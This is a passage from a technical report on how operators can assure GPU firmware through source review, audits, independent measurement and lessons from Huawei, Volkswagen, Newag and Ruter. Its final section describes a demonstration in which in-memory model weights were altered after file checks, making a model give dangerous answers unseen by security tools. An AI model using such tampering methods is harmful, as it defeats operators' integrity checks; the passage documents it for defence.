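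The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. That year it completed 39 product evaluations and told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, according to the 2019 report of the HCSEC Oversight Board, which the head of the NCSC chaired. An evaluation therefore took at most about one staff-year on average, since the staff also had other work.

The centre used its access to the source to find problems that outside tests would probably have missed. In one version of Huawei's software for 4G base stations, it found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four OpenSSL releases, along with 304 partial copies. Anyone fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have had to find and correct every affected copy. The next major version had only 6 full and 17 partial copies, but it still appeared to contain 10 publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back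 to 2006.

The centre also examined the finished program from one of the base station's processing boards. Huawei's own rules required the safe variants of one family of memory-copying functions, but about 11% of the direct calls to that family used unsafe variants, which are a common source of security flaws.

Huawei's patches also needed review. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that switched off other protective checks, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

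In its reports of 2018, 2019 and 2020, the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment. It did not blame the centre, whose work it repeatedly called world-class. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the board said that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but that it saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products that year. Reading the code gave operators a good account of the defects but no way to make Huawei write better code.

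### Matching the source to the installed program

The reviewers also had to know that the code they read was the code in British networks. Binary equivalence is proof that the vendor built the installed program from the source code that was reviewed. In outline, it takes four steps:

1. The vendor gives the reviewers the source code, the build instructions and the compiler, which turns source code into a program the machine can run.
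2. The reviewers build the program themselves.
3. They compare the result with the file that the vendor released and explain every difference, such as a date stamp.
4. The operator checks that its machines run the released file.

The centre needed about eight years to do this for a handful of products.

| Year | Progress on binary equivalence |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt fails because Huawei's head office has been sending only part of the source code |
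| 2016 | Huawei promises complete code and build environments |
| 2017 | Huawei finishes sending the complete code; work continues on four pilot products |
| 2018 | The centre can reproduce one of the four, but no British operator can install that version because it depends on other versions that their networks do not have |
| 2019 | The centre verifies eight product builds |
| 2020 | Huawei again provides eight builds that meet the requirement and promises the same for all its network products sold in the UK from December |

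The centre discovered the incomplete deliveries only because it tried to rebuild the products. The HCSEC Oversight Board noted in 2018 that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the staff had been reviewing products without all of their source code.

Huawei's way of building software caused most of the later delay. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its compilers could produce different programs from the same source. Components with identical version numbers sometimes had significantly different contents. By 2019, Huawei had improved the process for certain products, but the HCSEC Oversight Board still called binary equivalence "a bespoke project" because Huawei did the work specially for Britain rather than as a routine part of each release.

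Reviewing multiple versions of a product added to the centre's work. In 2019 it had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. Huawei said all five versions came from one global product line, but the patches were so large that the centre had to treat each version as a separate codebase.

Even a perfect match shows only that the reviewers' findings, good or bad, apply to the deployed program. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned that a match "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security".

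### What became of the centre

In July 2020, the British government decided to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by 2027, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*. New US sanctions had restricted Huawei's chip supply, and the NCSC feared it could no longer get enough assurance about some redesigned products. The oversight board therefore expected operators to submit far fewer new products.

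The sanctions also made it harder for the centre to buy testing tools, because it was part of Huawei's British company. In November 2020 the centre moved to a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly.

The 2021 report appears to be the last one published, so outsiders can no longer see what the centre finds. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cited a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to shelve publication. Work in Banbury was continuing at that time. According to CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, the company was still active in December 2025, when it filed a routine statement.

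In 2013, a parliamentary committee questioned whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters and recommended that its staff be government employees, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei continued to own the centre, but the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year. The audits mostly found small lapses. In 2020, for example, Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late.

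### Process audits and set tests

The Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), run by the mobile operators' trade association, the GSMA, is less intrusive. Auditors examine how a vendor designs, builds and repairs its products, and ask for evidence that its staff follow the written process, which might include proof that a second programmer reviewed each change. The auditors do not normally review the code themselves.

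An accredited laboratory then tests the product against the Security Assurance Specifications (SCAS), written by the standards body 3GPP. These contain general requirements for all network equipment and further requirements for each type. The laboratory checks, for instance, that the product rejects altered software and has no unnecessary network services running. It also sends malformed messages to see whether the product crashes.

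One audit can serve every operator that buys the product, and the vendor does not have to hand over its source. But a product can meet the listed requirements and still contain poor code. In August 2020, Huawei announced that its 4G base station had passed NESAS. A month later, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the centre's latest analysis of Huawei's 4G base station software had found poor coding practices and badly managed components. The two assessments looked for different things and may have covered different versions.

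Operators could use the SCAS method for accelerators without waiting for access to source code. A common specification might require a GPU to obey its power cap after a driver restart, reject firmware with a lower security number than its stored minimum, and clear its memory before a new tenant arrives. Network operators and vendors both belong to 3GPP, so the buyers help write the tests. The Open Compute Project already has a common management interface for accelerators and would be an obvious place for buyers and vendors to write accelerator tests together.

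### How nuclear plants accept commercial equipment

American nuclear plants are a small market for makers of electronic controllers and sensors, so many suppliers stopped maintaining the special quality programmes that nuclear rules require. Under commercial-grade dedication, the plant's owner or a specialist company can instead accept an ordinary commercial product for a safety function, provided that the party accepting it checks the product and takes responsibility for the result.

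The buyer first lists the product's critical characteristics, the properties that the safety function depends on. For digital equipment, these include dependability, which covers how carefully the supplier wrote and controls the software. The buyer then chooses from four methods to verify each characteristic.

| Method | What the buyer does | Equivalent for a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Special tests and inspections | Tests the product after it arrives | Measure power against the cap under many workloads |
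| Commercial-grade survey | Visits the supplier and checks its quality controls | Check how the vendor reviews, builds and signs firmware |
| Source verification | Watches the supplier make or test the particular item | Watch the vendor build and sign one release |
| Performance record | Examines how the product has behaved elsewhere | Collect failure data from other operators using the same version |

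"Source" in the third row means the supplier's premises, not source code. Buyers usually combine the methods because no single one is enough for complex software. Tests after delivery cannot cover every state of a program, and a good record elsewhere may reflect easier conditions.

The performance record could be particularly useful for GPUs, because large operators accumulate running time quickly. Suppose several operators have run one firmware version for a total of 300,000 GPU-hours without a certain kind of failure. If the true rate were one failure per 100,000 GPU-hours, they would have expected three failures, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. Ten thousand GPUs would reach 300,000 GPU-hours in 30 hours. The assumptions are the same as for the firmware trials described earlier.

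Dedication suits equipment that changes rarely. A plant can keep the same controller firmware for a decade, and it has to evaluate any new version before relying on it. An operator that treated GPU drivers this way would miss urgent security fixes. It could still use a list of critical characteristics, because re-checking ten listed properties after every update is easier than keeping up a general judgment that the vendor is competent.

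### The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. reviews

The Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme, or S.A.F.E., comes closest to what a GPU operator needs. The Open Compute Project (OCP) published it in 2023, partly because cloud companies were each paying for separate reviews of the same devices. The *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page lists GPUs and accelerators among the devices of concern. Vendors choose a reviewer from an approved list, and reviewers apply to join the list and pay a fee.

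Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe the process from the reviewer's side in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*. They work for NCC Group, a security company on the approved list.

1. The vendor supplies design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers.
2. The reviewer writes or checks a threat model, which states who might attack the device, how, and what the attacker would gain.
3. The reviewer examines the device, including its source code, within an agreed scope.
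4. The vendor receives a detailed confidential report and repairs what it can.
5. The reviewer tests the repairs and updates the report.
6. If the vendor asks for it, the reviewer produces a short-form report for publication.

Reviews have three scopes, each of which includes the ones before it. Scope 1 covers flaws that could compromise a single component. Scope 2 adds interactions between components. Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's power supply to make the chip skip a security check. A GPU contains several processors that check one another's firmware, so an operator should ask for at least Scope 2. Kondziela and colleagues found that one device had unclear boundaries between its main system and a protected area, which would have let an attacker move between them.

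The short-form report is a digitally signed file (IOActive, *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services*, 2026). It identifies the product and firmware version, gives a hash of the firmware and lists the unresolved problems. An operator could compute the hash of the GSP firmware file in its driver package and compare it with the hash in the report. Microsoft describes such reviews as a complement to attestation because they give some evidence of the firmware's quality.

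Each report covers one firmware release on one product. For the next release, the vendor tells the reviewer what has changed in the design, documents and source code, and the reviewer concentrates on those changes.

The reviews have no pass mark, so a published report shows only that an approved company carried out a review in the standard way. Marketing can obscure this. AMI, which supplies start-up and management firmware to server makers, announced that it had achieved S.A.F.E. "certification", and an Open Compute Project executive used the same word. An operator should ignore the label and read the list of remaining problems, though a short list could result from good code, thorough repairs or a shallow review.

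S.O.L.I.D., a companion to S.A.F.E., sets security requirements for devices. S.A.F.E. reviewers look for weaknesses rather than work through a checklist. An operator can attach the S.O.L.I.D. requirements to a purchase order, then ask the vendor which ones the product meets and which of those answers an outside reviewer has checked.

### Thirty person-days on Caliptra

A modest review of Caliptra, the open root of trust, found 26 vulnerabilities in code that was already public, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023). Microsoft hired NCC Group for the review in August 2023. Two consultants, supported by two colleagues, spent 30 person-days on Caliptra's fixed start-up code and its changeable firmware, and found nearly one vulnerability per person-day.

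The most serious flaw was in the fixed code. A malicious chip around Caliptra could interfere with the hardware that computes hashes, making Caliptra check a clean firmware file but load a malicious one. Nobody can change this code once a factory has built it into a chip, so the review was useful largely because it came early. If reviewers found a similar flaw in a GPU already on sale, operators would know about it, but the vendor might not be able to fix it.

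The Caliptra team had fixed all the problems by 13 October 2023, including one that NCC Group found only while checking earlier fixes. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, but hundreds of sections of the code turn some of those protections off. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that there were too many of these sections to cover in the time available, so the reviewers gave priority to those an attacker could reach from outside.

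The full report is public, which is unusual for a S.A.F.E. review. Unlike a short-form report, it lets an operator judge how deep the review went. NCC Group had helped to design S.A.F.E., so its account of the programme is not neutral.

### The MI300X and the public list

According to Microsoft, AMD was one of the first companies to prototype a short-form report, for its Instinct MI300X AI accelerator. This shows that a vendor of closed accelerator firmware can accept outside review, but not that the firmware is free of flaws.

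In February 2025, security bulletins described several more vulnerabilities in the MI300X. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6008, February 2025* (2025) describes a group affecting its power management firmware. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) describes another affecting a management controller, where someone with the right privileges could use a manipulated Redfish command to crash services on the BMC. The review may not have covered these components or versions, so the bulletins do not prove that the reviewer missed anything, but they show why an operator needs to know which of an accelerator's processors a review included.

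A vendor may also leave a known flaw unfixed. In May 2026, CIRCL's *CVE-2024-21950* (2026) marked a memory-reading flaw in the MI300X's remote management firmware "No fix planned". An attacker would need privileged access, and CIRCL lists no known attacks, but an operator that expected to use the accelerator for years would have to protect it another way.

The published reports are in the programme's public GitHub repository, sorted by vendor, year and product. When S.A.F.E. started, the Open Compute Project named AMD, SK hynix and Intel as participating companies, but not NVIDIA. An operator should look for an entry with the exact model and firmware version before assuming that an accelerator has a report. An entry for an NVIDIA network card would not cover the GSP firmware in an NVIDIA GPU. If there is no entry, the vendor may still have paid for a review and decided not to publish the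 result.

Operators can already find firmware review reports for other parts of a server. AMI had its start-up firmware and its BMC firmware reviewed in 2024, and a newer BMC release followed in October 2025, according to AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025). Server makers often adapt such firmware to their own machines, so operators should compare the hash in the report with the hash of the file they receive.

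### The cost of reviewing every release

GPU firmware changes much more often than the code in a root of trust. If a reviewer reads everything once and then only the changes, the cost for one year is roughly

C = r × (F + n × c),

where F is the effort for the first full review in person-days, n is the number of later releases, c is the effort for each of them, and r is the price of a person-day.

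If the first review takes 220 person-days, about the one staff-year that HCSEC had for each product, and reviews of 12 later releases take 20 person-days each, the total is 460 person-days. At $2,500 per person-day, that would cost $1.15 million. Reviewing all 13 releases in full would cost about $7.2 million.

| Who shares the $1.15 million | Cost per GPU |
|---|---|
| One operator with 1,000 GPUs | $1,150 |
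| Operators with 100,000 GPUs in total | $11.50 |
| Buyers of a million GPUs | $1.15 |

A vendor can easily afford the review, but a small operator probably cannot. The effort per change and the daily price are assumptions, but the cost per GPU falls so steeply that changing them would hardly affect this conclusion.

The estimate also assumes a single line of releases. If NVIDIA's parallel driver series have substantially different GSP firmware, the reviewer faces the same problem HCSEC did with five versions of one base station. Operators could reduce the cost by agreeing on one long-term support series and paying only for reviews of it.

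Time is harder to save, because two reviewers would need two weeks for 20 person-days of work, and an operator might be leaving a known flaw open meanwhile. The review can run alongside the operator's own trial of the new version. The operator can also install an urgent fix first and leave the review and its other tests until afterward, as long as the contract requires the vendor to provide the code for that release. AI could shorten the work, as its discovery of the 18-year-old start-up error suggests, but the vendor would have to let the reviewer run the model where the source code cannot leak.

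### Who chooses the reviewer and the questions

Under S.A.F.E., the vendor picks the reviewer, so a reviewer that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The approved list limits this problem, and Kondziela and colleagues say that a reviewer can refuse to issue the short report if the vendor has withheld information. But S.A.F.E. still protects operators less well than the British arrangement did. HCSEC normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In one serious case in 2019, it withheld the full details from Huawei until the British side had assessed the danger.

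A large customer can ask for similar terms. It could choose the reviewer from the approved list, change the reviewer every few years, and read the confidential report under a nondisclosure agreement. The vendor could still pay for the review.

The questions matter as much as the reviewer. Security reviewers look for ways in which an attacker could misuse the firmware, and an official update that lowers a GPU's maximum clock speed is not an attack. A reviewer who noticed the change might have no reason to report it. The operator should therefore have its own questions added to the threat model before the review starts:

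- Can any command from outside the server slow the chip down or disable it?
- Does the firmware recognise particular kinds of work and treat them differently?
- Which limits protect the hardware, and which are product decisions?
- Can a tenant override a power cap that the operator has set?

A reviewer with the source code could answer most of these questions far more reliably than anyone testing the firmware from outside. The answers would reveal little that helps a competitor.

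### When nobody can reproduce the build

A hash in a short-form report identifies a firmware file but does not prove that the vendor built the file from the reviewed source. The operator should ask whether the reviewer built the firmware independently or copied the hash from the vendor.

The reviewer does not have the vendor's signing key, so its build of signed GPU firmware will lack the signature, and the comparison has to exclude that part of the file. If the vendor encrypts the file, it also has to provide a decrypted copy and show that this copy matches the released one. None of this is difficult if the build process is orderly. Huawei's build process was disorderly, and a GPU vendor that has never tried to reproduce a build may find similar problems.

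If the vendor cannot reproduce its builds, the reviewer can bring its own copy of the reviewed source, watch the vendor compile and sign it, and record the hash of the result. This procedure resembles source verification in the nuclear industry. Watching a build gives weaker assurance than building independently, because the vendor controls the machine and the compiler. The reviewer can partly compensate by examining sections of the finished program directly, as HCSEC did with the base station.

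An operator should ask for reproducible builds before it pays for a deep review. The vendor only has to set them up once, and a reviewer can then check each release with little extra work. Reproducible builds also expose missing source code, something HCSEC took years to establish.

### What a small operator can do

Huawei accepted the British centre because it wanted to sell to every large telephone company in the country, and the government spoke for all of them. An operator with 1,000 GPUs has no comparable influence over NVIDIA, especially if its tenants' software runs only on NVIDIA's chips.

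A small operator's best chance is to benefit from what larger customers demand. Microsoft helped to create S.A.F.E., and when a cloud company persuades a vendor to publish a report, every buyer of the same model and firmware can read it. Small operators can help by asking for the report in every tender, even if they would buy anyway, because a vendor that hears the same request from 50 customers has a commercial reason to agree. They can also jointly pay for a review of one widely used release, as British operators in effect shared one centre.

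Several companies sell servers with the same GPUs, so a small operator can choose one whose BMC and start-up firmware have published reviews. For the GPU itself, the operator will often have to accept that nobody outside the vendor has read the code, and focus on the critical characteristics it can test.

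## Test what the firmware does without its source

The operator can test how the firmware behaves even when nobody outside the vendor has read the code. These tests work well for steady, measurable properties such as power draw, but poorly for behaviour that appears only under conditions the tester did not think of.

### Write down the expected result first

An operator can test each property in four steps:

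1. Before running anything, write down the expected result and the acceptable error. "The GPU obeys its power cap" is too vague to fail. "With a 700 W cap, this job draws less than 715 W on average over any 10 seconds" can fail.
2. Measure with an instrument that the GPU's firmware does not control, and record the GPU's own reading beside it.
3. Repeat the test on the same GPUs after every firmware or driver update, and at irregular times in between.
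4. Investigate any difference. Repeat the test, return one server to the old version if the GPU allows it, and change one thing at a time. Then send the measurements to the vendor and ask for an explanation.

Many differences have nothing to do with firmware. A warmer room, a worn fan or a new monitoring script can all change a result.

| Property | Instrument outside the GPU |
|---|---|
| Power | Meter on the server's power supplies |
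| Speed | Clock on another computer |
| Temperature | Separate probe in the cooling air or liquid |
| Network connections | Recorder attached to the network switch |
| Correct answers | The same calculation on another vendor's chip |

### What nvidia-smi missed on the A100 and H100

Power is a good place to start because the GPU's own reading is easy to get and compare with a meter's. The reading comes from a sensor on the board, and NVIDIA's software processes it before nvidia-smi displays it.

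The main study of these readings is *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), in which Yang, Adámek and Armour tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 generations. They wrote a program that switched each GPU between high and low power in a regular pattern, then worked out from the readings how the software averaged them. For about 20 GPUs that they had physical access to, they also put a meter between the power supply and the card and took 5,000 measurements a second.

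The A100 updated its power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading covered only 25 of them, so the power drawn during the other 75 didn't affect it. Suppose a job repeatedly draws 400 W for 25 ms and then 100 W for 75 ms. Its average is 175 W, but nvidia-smi could show 400 W or 100 W, depending on when the job started. The researchers saw this effect with a real program, whose readings on the A100 ranged from 80 to 200 W.

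The H100's "instant" reading had the same gap. By default, nvidia-smi showed a one-second average on that chip, which is smoother but lags behind changes in power. On the GH200, a module that combines a Hopper GPU with a CPU, the instant reading covered only 20% of the time. It also included the CPU's power, although its name suggested GPU power alone.

NVIDIA's documentation gave the error in GPU power readings as ±5 W, but Yang and colleagues found that it was closer to ±5% of the reading, or 35 W for a GPU drawing 700 W. The error was very consistent on any one GPU, so comparing a GPU's readings before and after an update is much safer than comparing two GPUs.

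Driver updates could also change the reading. On most Ampere cards other than the A100, drivers from before March 2023 averaged power over one second. Version 530 averaged it over 100 ms, and later versions went back to one second and offered the shorter average as a separate option. An operator that installed version 530 would have seen new spikes in its power records even if the GPUs drew the same power. Only an external meter could have shown that the spikes came from the change in measurement.

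The researchers reduced the average error in measured energy use from 39% to 5% without special equipment. They ran each job at least 32 times in a row or for at least five seconds, discarded the readings from the start, and repeated the trial four times with random delays. On the A100, they added short pauses so the 25 ms measurement windows fell on different parts of the job.

### Newer measurements and newer chips

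Some of the error comes from how people collect the readings. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated meter to a server with four H100s and trained 500 small image-recognition models on one of the GPUs. Over complete training runs, nvidia-smi's energy figures had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter's. For single passes through the training data, which took about 12 seconds each, the correlation was only 0.64.

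The script was supposed to take ten readings a second, or nearly 120 per pass, but in 39% of the passes it took ten or fewer. When the researchers took readings directly from NVML, the software library that nvidia-smi uses, the correlation for single passes rose to 0.99. An operator should check how many readings it collected before blaming the firmware for a strange result.

Many data-centre GPUs also have a counter that adds up all the energy they have used. Two readings of it give the average power:

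P = (E₂ − E₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

where E is the counter's value in joules and t is the time in seconds. A counter that really adds up continuously has no 75 ms gaps. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that Blackwell server cards had this counter even though nvidia-smi's list of available readings indicated that they did not. The researchers found it by asking NVML directly. Their software also refuses to treat a zero as a measurement, a sensible rule for any operator, since a broken counter could otherwise look like a large saving.

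*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) compared power readings from an RTX 5080, a Blackwell gaming card, with those from a cheap smart plug that measured the whole computer. Across 13,571 pairs of readings, the two rose and fell almost one for one, with a slope of 0.97. This is encouraging, but readings taken once a second cannot show whether short spikes go unrecorded, and a B200 may behave differently from a gaming card.

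Power and energy readings are still limited on some accelerators. NVIDIA's GB10, a small Blackwell system for desks and local sites, has no energy counter that users can reach through a supported interface, according to *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026). On AMD's MI250X accelerator, the power reading is a running average that hides short spikes. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) therefore calculates power from the energy counter and checks the result against separate sensors in the server. The two agreed to within 5% on one system and 1% on another.

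### Use an external meter

A meter on the power supplies measures the whole server, so the operator has to separate the GPUs' power from that of everything else. This is difficult because the other parts' power use changes with load. Kocher and colleagues found that the parts of their server without their own sensors used 783 W when the server was idle and 941 W under a heavy CPU load. An operator who subtracted the idle figure under that load would overestimate the GPUs' power by 158 W.

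Running the same job before and after an update avoids most of this problem, because the rest of the server does the same work both times. If an update makes each of eight GPUs draw 20 W more, the meter reading will rise by at least 160 W.

The operator can also watch the power that no sensor accounts for:

P(other) = P(server) − P(GPUs) − P(CPUs) − P(memory).

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) calculates this figure for a server with two Blackwell cards, using GPU counters, CPU counters and the BMC's sensors. Suppose an update made two GPUs drawing 600 W each under-report their power by 5%. Their reported total would fall by 60 W, the server's total would stay the same, and P(other) would rise by 60 W. The BMC is useful because it runs different firmware from the GPU. A meter from an unrelated company is better, and many data centres already have one in the power strip of each rack.

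*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that accurate power meters need extra equipment and are hard to install across a large cluster. An operator can fit them to a few servers of each model, use those servers to check the GPUs' built-in readings, and rely on the built-in readings elsewhere. *PowerSensor3* (2025) describes a fast, open-source meter that detected dips in the power of an NVIDIA workstation card that NVML missed. The built-in readings of an AMD workstation card closely matched the same meter.

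### Run the same jobs every time

A fixed job is useful only if the conditions are fixed too. A hot chip uses more power than a cool one for the same work, so the order of the tests can change the result. *Kareus* (2026), which describes a system for saving energy in training, repeated each small piece of work for five seconds and then let the GPU cool for another five. This brought the GPU below 32°C in the server used, but other servers will need different times.

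*The Model Parking Tax* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of an H100's idle power was less than 0.17 W under constant conditions. In a test controlled this well, a 1 W shift after a firmware update would stand out on a single GPU but be far too small to see at the server's power supplies.

Steady jobs also need few readings. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimated how much of a GB200's computing capacity was used during 50 minutes of matrix multiplication. The estimate was about 55%, and reading the clock speed every 30 seconds instead of every second changed it by less than a quarter of a percentage point. An operator can therefore check thousands of GPUs without collecting much data.

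Operators should store each result with the firmware and driver versions, the clock settings and a fingerprint of the test program. Without these records, an engineer who finds a 2% slowdown a year later cannot tell whether somebody edited the test. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) gives a good example: its software keeps fingerprints for 3,952 files and produces no results if any file it needs has changed.

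The set of jobs should include heavy arithmetic, heavy memory use, communication between GPUs, and some of the operator's real work. The operator should compare the answers as well as the speed. Small differences in the answers are normal because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, so the test needs either settings that fix the order or a stated tolerance.

### Record the management traffic

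Recording a server's network traffic can reveal communication that no power test would find. The operator can configure a switch to copy all traffic from the BMC's port to a recorder, then list every address the BMC contacts, when, and how much data it sends. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but not these details. The first recording serves as a baseline, and the operator needs an explanation for any new address that appears after an update.

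Inside the server, engineers can log the commands that the open kernel driver sends to the GSP, as Gu and colleagues did. Running the fixed jobs with the management network disconnected is also worthwhile, because a GPU slowdown would mean that some part of the server depends on an outside connection.

A quiet recording is weak evidence, however. Firmware that waits for a command has no need to send anything until the command arrives.

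### What 299 tests can show

An operator with 10,000 GPUs cannot test them all every week, but it can test a random sample. If a share p of the GPUs deviates from the expected behaviour and the operator tests n of them, the chance of meeting at least one deviating GPU is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 299, this is 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or 95%. Smaller problems need many more tests.

| Share of GPUs that deviate | Random tests for a 95% chance of meeting one |
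|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| A single GPU out of 10,000 | 9,500 |

The operator has to choose the GPUs at random from the whole cluster. Testing only the spare servers would miss a bad batch that went straight into service.

The formula assumes that the test always exposes a deviating GPU. If it does so only with probability q, the chance of detecting at least one becomes 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. With q = 0.5, the operator needs to test 598 GPUs instead of 299. If the deviation appears only under a condition that the test never creates, q is zero and testing more GPUs will not reveal it.

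Sampling therefore suits faults that differ between GPUs, such as a damaged sensor or a server that missed an update. A hidden rule in a signed image is on every GPU with that image, so one GPU is enough to find it if the test includes the condition that triggers it. Without that condition, testing more GPUs doesn't help. Makers of cars and trains have already sold equipment with this kind of rule.

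### Volkswagen's cars recognised the laboratory

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with engine software that detected official emissions tests. It used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and follows a published speed pattern, and nobody needs to steer. The software turned the emissions controls fully on under those conditions and reduced them on the road.

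The regulators' instruments were accurate and independent of the car, but repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable meters on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times.

The measurements showed that something was wrong but not why. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that helped little. In September 2015, more than a year after the researchers had published their results, it admitted to using the software. About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

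Firmware can recognise a well-known GPU benchmark as easily as a car's software can recognise an official driving pattern. NVIDIA's mining limiter identified one type of program and slowed it down, and firmware could likewise identify a benchmark and speed it up. The operator should therefore keep some test jobs private, change them from time to time, and also measure ordinary production work.

### Newag's trains stopped at rival workshops

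In 2022, several Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after maintenance. SPS, an independent workshop, had underbid Newag by about $750,000 for the contract to service 11 of them. The train's computer showed that everything was ready, but no power reached the motors, and the 20,000 pages of instructions did not explain why. badcyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) describes how SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacker group.

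The engineers had no source code, and the official tools could load software onto the train's computer but not copy it out. The engineers found a debugging connection and used it to copy the memory byte by byte. They compared computers from working and stranded trains to find values that differed. By changing those values, they got a train moving less than an hour before the railway's managers arrived to discuss ending the contract.

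Finding the reason took months more. The code contained the map coordinates of several workshops, most of them belonging to Newag's competitors, and disabled a train that had spent at least 10 days in one of these workshops. Other trains had code that stopped them after a million kilometres or when somebody replaced a certain part. Dragon Sector examined 29 trains and found undocumented functions like these in 24.

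One train reported a broken compressor on 21 November 2022, although the compressor was fine. The code produced this false report whenever the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. Those conditions hold on only 21 days a year, 21 to 30 November and 21 to 31 December. An annual test in June would never have triggered the false report, no matter how many trains it covered, but a weekly test would have triggered it within a year.

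Newag denies that it put the locks there. It sued SPS and Dragon Sector for defamation and copyright infringement, according to Krechetov and Savenkova. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the engineers' conclusions credible.

Watching the network would not have revealed the rules, because they were already in the installed software. Dragon Sector also said that nobody could update the trains remotely, according to Railway Technology. One train had a device with a mobile modem that received the status of the lock, so recording its traffic might have raised questions. The railway could see only that its trains stood still, and it learned the cause because outsiders could copy and read the code. A GPU's protections may prevent that.

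### Ruter took two buses into a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested whether a manufacturer could interfere with its electric buses. It took a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL into a disused mine that blocked outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* gives the results.

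Unlike the VDL bus, the Yutong bus could receive updates over the air, through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. The connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out.

Yutong replied that nobody could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through its software, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). It also said it installs updates only with the operator's approval and that they affect only comfort, displays and diagnostics, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The first claim is consistent with Ruter's finding, because a bus that loses power stops even if nobody touches its brakes. The claim that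 updates affect only those functions is harder to reconcile with a connection to the battery system. A limit that Yutong chooses to observe is also weaker than one built into the bus.

Ruter did not need to read the software to find a route by which Yutong could stop a bus. It did not find a hidden command or an attempt to use one. It also found that the bus had only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter could delay incoming updates and inspect them first.

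The finding still matters to other operators. In September 2026, Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, was planning to tighten its own security (Hemmer-Hansen (2026), in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*). That same month, one of the experts who had helped Ruter argued that adding or removing a SIM card would not solve the problem (Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*).

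A GPU operator can copy Ruter's method with one server on an isolated network. Its engineers list every connection, including the BMC, the network cards and any wireless parts, and trace which of them can reach the GPU's firmware or power controls. They can also try to create some of the conditions that might trigger a hidden rule.

| Possible trigger | How to create it in a test |
|---|---|
| Signs of a benchmark | Measure tenants' ordinary jobs, with their permission |
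| A date | Set the clock on a spare server forward, and also test throughout the year |
| Running time | Keep some of the oldest GPUs in the test group |
| A place | Run the same test at every site |
| A replaced part | Test after each repair |
| A command from outside | Only possible if the tester knows the command |

Changing the server's clock will not trigger behavior that depends on the firmware's own count of running hours. Behavior triggered by an unknown command is even harder to find. If the command contained a secret 64-bit number, there would be about 18 quintillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a second would need up to 585,000 years.

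### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

The demonstration that Eclypsium published with NVIDIA in October 2026, mentioned in the first section, relied on a gap in how operators check AI models. Operators often check the file of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, before loading it, but the model then runs from a copy in memory. A component with enough privileges can alter that copy after the check, the researchers wrote, according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

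In one example, the researchers altered the model's weights, and it then gave faulty and even dangerous answers, Lyngaas reported. Conventional security tools missed the compromise, according to Eclypsium, probably because they look for suspicious files, programs and connections, and the model keeps running normally when a few of its weights change.

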